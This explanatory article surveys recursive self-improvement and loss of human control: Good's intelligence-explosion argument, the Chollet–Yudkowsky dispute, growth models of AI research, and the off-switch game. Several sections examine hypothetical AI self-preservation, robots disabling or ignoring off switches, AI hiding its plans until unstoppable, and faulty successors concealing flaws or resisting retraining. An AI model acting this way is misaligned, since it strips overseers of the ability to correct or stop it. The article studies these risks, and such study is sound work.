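# Self-improving AI and the fear of losing control: the argument and the debate since 2017

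## What self-improving AI and loss of control mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system builds a better AI system, which in turn builds a better one. It differs from ordinary progress in software because the ability to improve also improves. Writers on the subject call the process an intelligence explosion if it keeps speeding up until AI far exceeds human ability. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer, correct or stop an AI system, though official texts define it in several competing ways. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines able to design better machines could escape human control. Sceptics answer that improvement will bring diminishing returns, or that people will keep control of the process however fast it goes.

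### How developers make a model

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed recipe for combining them with whatever the user types. At first the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. A training program then feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and calculates what small change to each number would have improved the prediction. It makes those changes and repeats the process through trillions of words, so no person chooses any of the individual numbers.

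A network that predicts text well is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also set it tasks, let it make many attempts, score the attempts, and adjust the network's numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a human rater, another model, or a simple check such as whether code runs.

Developers work this way because nobody knows how to write the behaviour out by hand. People can recognise a clear explanation or a funny joke, but they cannot list the rules that would produce one. So developers choose the data, the size of the network and the scoring, and training produces the behaviour. They can test that behaviour, but they cannot yet work it out from the network's numbers the way a programmer reads code.

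This means developers may get a system that differs from what they wanted. For example, a firm might train a customer-service model by giving it a high score whenever a customer closes a complaint. The model could earn high scores by solving people's problems or by making complaining so tiresome that customers give up. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the absence of that match. Neither word implies that the system has feelings or wishes.

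An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Some of the model's outputs are commands, such as "open this file" or "run this test". Ordinary software carries them out and returns the results, which the model uses to produce its next command. AI research is largely done in the same way. Someone edits a training program, runs it, looks at the results and edits it again. An agent that is good at programming can therefore, in principle, work on the kind of process that produced it.

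### From Good to Bostrom

The argument is much older than this technology. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave a version of it in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

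The widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make. Good favoured building it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which still looks plausible. He also thought that someone would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

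Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this is the weak step in his argument. The ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better that machine will be. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the gains never add up to more than twice the first, however many rounds there are. Hall (2007) made a related point in *Self-Improving AI*. Even if people can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either can improve without limit. Good's argument also needs what the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. This thesis is an empirical claim and does not follow from Good's definitions.

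Good also attached a condition: the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage, including this condition, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but objected that Good had not pursued the idea's consequences. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

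Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) laid claim to the term "seed AI" for the starting form of a self-improving machine in *Re: AI*, a message to an internet mailing list. He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent and repeat the process until it hit the limits of the hardware or became clever enough to build new infrastructure of its own. Yudkowsky was replying to someone who had dismissed the fear of seed AI turning on humanity, and he was not worried about it either. He later changed his mind about where self-improvement might lead, though his technical picture of it changed much less. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the purpose of their institute as reducing the risk of a catastrophe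 from an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these ideas to many readers in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. He placed the danger at a "crossover" point, after which most of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium-speed rise to superintelligence looked likely and that he could not rule out a slow one. The summary's writer called this one of the book's most controversial arguments and did not find it convincing. Bostrom also described an AI that hides its plans until nobody is strong enough to stop it. He did not treat disaster as certain, and the publisher, in its description of the book, asks how people might achieve a "controlled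 detonation".

At the start of 2017, the case for an intelligence explosion was still mostly informal reasoning about machines that nobody had built. It depended largely on how much more intelligence could be gained by using intelligence to create it. Yudkowsky had conceded four years earlier that this was an open problem.

### Four meanings of "self-improvement"

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* objects that writers use "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything. The complaint is fair, because people apply the term to at least four different things, and a headline about self-improving AI may refer to any of them.

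One kind of self-improvement is practice at a single task. A spam filter that learns from the messages its owner marks as junk gets better at sorting mail month by month, but the learning rule its programmers wrote doesn't change. Sorting mail better doesn't make the filter any better at designing spam filters, so each improvement does nothing to help with the next.

Another is a system that edits its own tools or code. For example, an office assistant program that keeps making mistakes when it converts dates in a spreadsheet might write itself a small converter and save it for next time. Several research systems do more ambitious versions of this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a preprint, sorts them by what the system changes: its instructions, its stored memories and skills, the numbers in the network, or the ordinary program code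 that surrounds the model. The review found that most of these systems soon stop improving. Having a model criticise and revise its own answers stops helping after a few rounds, and models without outside feedback often make their answers worse. Even the more elaborate systems depend on tests that people wrote.

AI can also speed up human researchers. A scientist asks a chatbot to write the code for an experiment and gets results on Tuesday instead of Friday. If she works on AI, this creates a feedback loop, because the better model that comes out of her research will help with the next project. But the loop depends on her, because she picks the question, decides whether to believe the result, and sets the pace of any work the chatbot cannot do.

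Last, an AI system might build its successor without human help. A rough analogy is a music teacher whose pupil becomes a better teacher than she was, and whose pupil's pupil becomes better still. The staff of an AI company might go home on Friday and return on Monday to find that their AI system had trained and tested a new model, which was already working on its own replacement. This is recursive self-improvement in the full sense, and it is what Good had in mind. The word "self" is loose, because the successor is a different system and is not guaranteed to share its builder's alignment.

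*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) helps with borderline cases by distinguishing three kinds of software. The first alters itself without any benefit, as some computer viruses do. The second improves within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns. The third improves its own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all present systems in the second category and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third.

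The other scheme concerns who does the work. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a series of stages. At first the AI contributes no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their design. It then improves a handful of its own parts. Next it does a significant portion of the work, while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity. Later it makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, but less well, and finally it equals and then surpasses them. On this view, there is no sharp line between AI that assists researchers and AI that builds its successor without people. A company can hand over a large share of its research to AI and still find its progress limited by the work its staff still do.

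### Two claims inside one worry

The fear of self-improving AI combines two claims, either of which can be true while the other is false. The first is that improvement will accelerate sharply once AI does the improving. The second is that people will lose control of AI as that happens.

If AI progress accelerates and people keep control, the result might be the utopia that Good mentioned in 1959. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that even a very rapid explosion is "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one", because the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Loss of control without acceleration gets less attention. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that systems well short of general human-level ability can be hard to control if organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.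 Such systems need not be conscious or hostile to do harm. Both claims may also be false, in which case AI is a powerful technology with a normal rate of accidents.

Conflating the claims leads to bad arguments. Yudkowsky complained of a circular argument that an intelligence explosion does not matter because monitoring will prevent it, and that a failure of monitoring does not matter because an explosion is impossible. People who argue this way never have to defend either half. Believers in the danger also reason in a circle, taking any sign of fast progress as evidence that control is slipping and any misbehaving chatbot as a sign that an explosion is near.

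Suppose one model helps its developers produce a better one in twelve months, and the better one helps them make a further gain of the same size in eight. This would suggest acceleration if the number of staff and the amount of computing power stayed the same. If the company tripled its computing power in the meantime, that alone might explain the shorter interval. Growth models represent acceleration with a single number, the returns to research (r), which is above 1 when each gain in AI ability makes the next come faster and below 1 when it makes the next come slower. The levelling-off that Zhang and colleagues describe is only weak evidence against acceleration, because most of the loops they reviewed change instructions, memory or surrounding code, and a system that could redesign the whole training process might behave quite differently.

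Evidence about control includes whether developers' predictions of a model's behavior hold after its release, whether an agent stops when told to and keeps to the files and networks it has permission to use, and whether oversight catches faults that testers have planted on purpose. Oversight means the checks by which people, or tools acting for them, notice and correct what an AI system does. Evidence about control is separate from evidence about acceleration. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is evidence about control even if it could never design a better model, while a model could halve the time needed to build its successor and still follow every instruction exactly.

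The claims do bear on each other, because speed eats into the time people have for noticing and correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky took this to be part of what an explosion means: if AI ability grows fast by human standards, plans that rely on people reacting to it will probably fail in the long run. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

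where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt it. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. That alone does not prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have had a wide margin to begin with, and a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe all along. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the formula is shorthand and yields no forecast. A cruder comparison is easier to make: how long people take to find and fix a serious fault in a model, against how long it takes for the next model to arrive.

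## The 2017 dispute over whether self-improvement runs away

How soon the next model arrives depends partly on whether AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In November 2017 François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used neural network library, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered in December with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published on the website of his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He went through the essay passage by passage, trying only to show that Chollet's arguments fail, and left the full case for an explosion to other writings. Because Chollet had claimed that an explosion is impossible, his conclusion could be wrong even if much of his reasoning holds.

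### Chollet's arguments and Yudkowsky's answers

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He argued that humans and octopuses are each good at being what they are, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. If he was right, it makes no sense to talk of raising an AI's intelligence without naming the problem it has to solve.

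Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds nobody lives in. Take a coin that may be biased. Under a simple rule known as Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of heads after M heads and N tails is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss about a two-thirds chance of heads. The rule adapts to any bias within a few hundred tosses, so it works in far more situations than a fixed guess of 73% heads. People are more general still, because they can spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, while the rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of this would help if every sequence of tosses were equally likely, because then even a thousand heads in a row would give no information about the next toss. But the real world has regularities, and they extend far enough that brains that evolved on Earth also work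 on the Moon.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point. Chollet added that the AI systems of the time were all specialized for narrow tasks, such as playing Go or labelling images. That was a fair description in 2017 but no longer is, since a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about law.

Chollet next argued that circumstances limit what people achieve more than their brains do, and that a superhuman AI would run into the same limit. He pointed out that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human abilities, that a gifted person ten thousand years ago had few ways to use that gift, and that people with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human talent varies too little to support this conclusion, because all humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger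 than other people's or ten thousand times faster. He added that Chollet's reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would suggest that humans could never reach the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets.

The chimpanzee comparison refutes the claim of impossibility, but it does not show how much a better mind could do with the same laboratories, computers and data. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might be only fifty times faster. If the computers were a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he guessed that progress would speed up by a factor of five at most. So he too expected most of the gain to be lost to bottlenecks, but he disagreed with Chollet about whether the remainder was large.

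Chollet also argued that human knowledge sits mostly outside anyone's head, in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that it takes a civilisation to build an AI, and that a single AI could no more build something superior to itself than a single person could. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had recently surpassed all the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations, after training for three days by playing against copies of itself. He also argued that large numbers of people do not always combine their abilities well, citing a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of opponents who agreed on their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters.

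Go is a doubtful stand-in for research, though. Every game has a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of them, whereas a new idea for training a large model may need weeks of computing before anyone can tell whether it works. Later events have partly supported each man. Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and language models did absorb a large share of civilisation's written knowledge during training, even though that knowledge was stored outside anyone's head. But the models still depend on human writing. When developers train each model on text from earlier ones, the results lose variety and deteriorate, an effect known as model collapse. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate limit on self-improvement, which would apply even to a system that understood itself perfectly.

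Chollet's best evidence came from history. He wrote that science, armies, factories and investments all use their own output to grow, yet advance steadily. He judged that physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that self-improvement is real, but that progress stays steady because changing one part of a system suddenly makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially, and that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, with nuclear chain reactions among the fast ones. He broadly agreed that recent science had progressed at a steady pace, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hamper a single AI.

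The growth of world output refutes Chollet's broadest claim, that no complex real system grows by a constant factor in each period. But it supports Yudkowsky's case less than he suggests. A savings account also grows by a constant percentage, and an intelligence explosion needs the percentage itself to rise. The number of people working in the economy and in science has also kept growing. The part of Chollet's case that has held up best is that steady progress takes more and more effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep progress steady. That finding doesn't settle the matter for AI, because the extra effort might come from the AI itself.

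### A formula for the dispute

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called the gain from using intelligence to create more of it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and noted that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's idea formally. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a small example of what a formal treatment has to capture. In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of computers stayed fixed.

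Suppose those computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. The easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but they get harder faster than the workforce grows only in the first.

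The general version adapts a standard economic model of innovation. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems and R for the research effort that goes into improving them. Then the proportional growth rate of A is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps: at λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and λ is lower if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as ability rises. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times faster corresponds to a λ of about 0.57.

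If AI does all the research, so that R is proportional to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of ability takes six months, about the pace at which Forethought thought AI software was improving in early 2025. Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as able.

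| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months | 605 months |

The results differ so much because a small factor compounds. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta(1-r)}$ times as long as the one before it, which is 0.87 times at r = 1.2 and 1.15 times at r = 0.8. At the second doubling the three cases are less than two months apart, and real measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide that gap. By the twentieth, the process has taken under four years at r = 1.2 and about fifty at r = 0.8. Taken literally, the formula at r = 1.2 fits infinitely many doublings into about 46 months. No physical process can do that, so r would have to fall at some point, but the formula doesn't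 show when.

r determines whether growth speeds up, while β affects how sharply. Eth and Davidson fix λ at 1 and let β vary, and on that convention the ten doublings take about 38 months at r = 1.2 and 148 months at r = 0.8. They also show that growth that later fizzles out can still be fast at first. They expect the arrival of millions of AI researchers to shorten the doubling time at once, perhaps to a month or two, whatever happens afterwards. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so ability would still rise about thirtyfold within the year.

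### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human research effort, before research is fully automated. If ability has been growing at a steady rate, the formula implies that r equals the growth rate of ability divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times ability doubles each time effort doubles.

Forethought relies on estimates of this kind by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need in training, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type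 of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson put most weight on vision and conclude that r is probably above 1. They add that a preliminary Epoch analysis found a value at least as high for language models.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the list of numbers makes it look. The estimates for vision alone range from progress that clearly fizzles out to progress that accelerates extremely fast. Headcounts don't measure changes in how good the researchers are. The estimates in the two Forethought studies also do not independently confirm each other, because, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in their follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), both draw heavily on the same work by Besiroglu and colleagues.

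In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher method and get an r of about 1. They take an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and divide that growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that effort also triples each year, because research staff and computing power have both grown at about that pace. The result depends heavily on which efficiency estimate they use. The others they list range from a 2.5-fold yearly gain for the initial training of the largest models to a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process. If effort still triples, these would give an r of about 0.8 and 2.1.

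### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

The main objection to this argument is that research takes more than labour. AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a great deal of computing power when the ideas are about large models. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. This is a version of Chollet's bottleneck that economists can express as an equation.

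Suppose effort is a blend in which labour has a weight of one third and computing power has two thirds:

$$R = L^{1/3}E^{2/3}.$$

The weight for labour is close to salaries' share of the cost of developing a model, which is about a third according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues quote. With E fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises R by only 26%. Growth then speeds up only if r is above 3, and only one of Epoch's central estimates, the one for logic puzzles, is that high. If labour and computing power cannot replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use.

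Forethought reasonably answers that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If every doubling of ability also doubles the number of useful experiments the chips can run, the effective value of E grows along with L and the threshold returns to r = 1. Each new model may also take months to train, but the same efficiency gains would shorten that delay.

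But this works only if researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments, and there is evidence against that. Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm gives no benefit until someone has the computing power to exploit it. AI researchers could then keep producing better designs while the models they could train stopped improving. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

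In reality the stock of chips would not stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this gives AI a second way to speed up its own progress. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. But adding chips is slower than rewriting software, because it requires factories, power stations and planning permission. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

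### The feedback loop in 2026

The formula above assumes that AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so an r above 1 would not be enough for progress to speed up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's partial contribution would sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities: r, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms. The product has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

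The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Judging by past models, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score. If r is 1, those seven points must in turn roughly triple the research effort for the loop to sustain itself. The economists estimate that each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

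The economists base the actual figure on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. Between then and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, the company's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, a little over half of what the loop needs. The engineers would have had to report a roughly tenfold gain to reach the threshold. The economists think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

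That conclusion is plausible, but the calculation gives it only weak support. The survey was released with Claude Mythos Preview, while the index score is for a different model. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones, as the economists themselves expect. Changing one input can also reverse the result. Using the estimate of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7% a point. The 9% would meet that requirement, unless research effort was also growing faster than the economists assumed. In July 2026, two of the economists discussed the paper in an informal note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

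An acceleration might also start and then stall. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that step to zero, the whole run would still cost half as much as before, and progress from that source would end. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. AI might also become superb at improving AI software, and at mathematics and programming generally, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

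Company accounts could supply much of the missing evidence. The economists show that, on simple assumptions, the response of research effort to better AI equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI models, multiplied by the value of a gain in quality relative to running more copies. Studies from 2023 imply a relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, and with r at 1, a company would have to spend somewhere between half and all of its research budget on running AI before the loop could sustain itself. The economists found no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend this way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

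## Why each improvement could weaken human control

A faster pace of improvement would leave people less time to correct an AI system. Writers on loss of control also give several reasons, some stronger than others, to expect a better system to be harder to correct whatever the pace.

### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that certain intermediate goals help achieve almost any final goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even without any fear of death, the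 robot would avoid plans in which somebody switches it off, because those plans are less likely to end with the coffee delivered.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that machines will have no urge to survive unless someone builds it in. He and Tony Zador argued this in an essay, and Russell challenged them in a public exchange. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that exchange. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, there is a small chance that a human will switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan always includes pressing the button. LeCun did not dispute the calculation. He answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee, that nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended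 goal without safeguards, and that people could add new terms to the goal when something went wrong. He compared this to manufacturers fitting brakes to cars because cars without them would kill people.

Russell and LeCun therefore disagreed more about whether designers would get the goals right than about how machines would behave. Russell cited Facebook itself as a counterexample, since it had set its system to maximise clicks and later had to stop because that was the wrong goal. LeCun thought the same episode supported his view, because the company had noticed the problem and changed the goal. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to mediate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the goals right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk with human survival at stake.

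LeCun is right that self-preservation is not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that whether staying in operation helps a system depends on its objective and the constraints around it. But LeCun's point about the coffee suits short errands better than research. If a company sets an AI system to work on improving its models, the task has no point at which it is finished. LeCun's remedy also assumes that engineers can write the missing terms into the goal, and developers do not make current models that way. This weakens Russell's argument as well, because a trained network may not pursue any single goal as consistently as his robot does.

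### The off-switch game

If a fixed goal gives a machine reason to avoid its off switch, a designer could try making the machine uncertain about its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this helps. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

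Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human knows whether the plan is good and the robot does not.

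Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10\,\varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon,$$

which beats acting only while ε is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, and p is above one half, deferring pays only while ε is below 1 − p. In other words, the human has to be less likely to misjudge the plan than the robot is.

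| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Improvement could therefore weaken the incentive to consult a human in two ways. A more capable system may be more certain of its plans, which lowers the error rate it can tolerate in the human. Its plans may also be harder to judge, so the human makes more errors. In the last row of the table, a human who is wrong one time in fifty is no longer worth consulting.

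Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a robot whose estimate of the plan's worth U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring, compared with the robot's next best option, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the real worth of the plan. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains.

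Less deference is sometimes the right result. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. The danger is a system that is more confident than it should be. Designers cannot avoid this simply by making the system very unsure, because an unsure system is less useful, and it loses more usefulness as the number of actions it has to choose among grows. The game also includes only one source of information, the human's decision. A system with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning what people want in some other way, and then deciding for itself.

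The conclusions also depend on how one models human mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this approach models an irrational human as someone aiming for the worst outcome, which is an odd way to describe ordinary mistakes.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised the more damaging objection that the robot's willingness to defer depends on its programmers having made no serious mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the game.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the risky action at either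 2 or 54. Both figures are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, and loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying it would lose 54 points. A switch that overrides the robot's judgement does help, because the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes healthy robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

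He concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that programmers can check rigorously, so that it works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same theory, so his paper corrects the off-switch result without refuting it. Uncertainty about human wishes gives a well-built system a reason to defer, but an off switch is most needed when the system has been built badly.

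### Goals that shift between successors

A solution to the off-switch problem for one system would need to carry over to the next. Carey found that rewarding a system for accepting shutdown does not reliably give it a reason to make the programs it creates accept shutdown too.

Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose each AI system has a 99% chance of passing the intended goals to its successor intact. The chance that they are still intact after 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If checks correct nine in ten faults, the chance at each step rises to 99.9%, and the chance after 50 generations rises to about 95%.

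These figures assume that a fault is equally likely at every step, regardless of what happened earlier, and that nobody repairs a fault once it has slipped through. If a training method that works once tends to keep working, a line of systems that gets through the first few steps will probably get through the rest, and 61% is too low. An estimate can also be too high if it wrongly treats checks as independent. Two independent checks that each miss one fault in ten together miss one in a hundred, which would raise the 50-generation figure to 99.5%. If both checks miss the same faults, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 95%.

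It is also doubtful that errors in an AI's goals would accumulate with each generation, because developers can compare each new model with their original intentions and retrain it. LeCun expected AI to be much easier to control than people because engineers can alter a machine's goals directly. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of sound systems at each step, but people find and repair half of all existing faults before the next generation. The chance that the current system is faulty then settles at about 2%, however many generations there are. But if a fault made a system conceal the problem or resist retraining, the repair rate would move towards zero, and the chance of intact goals would again fall with each generation.

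Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their own goals. This would make a misaligned system hard to repair, but it might also help an aligned system keep its successors aligned. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires agents to protect their goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue a goal it has. The argument works against the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. It is less reassuring about actual AI systems, since training could produce one that protects its goals whether or not rationality requires it.

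### Review that falls behind

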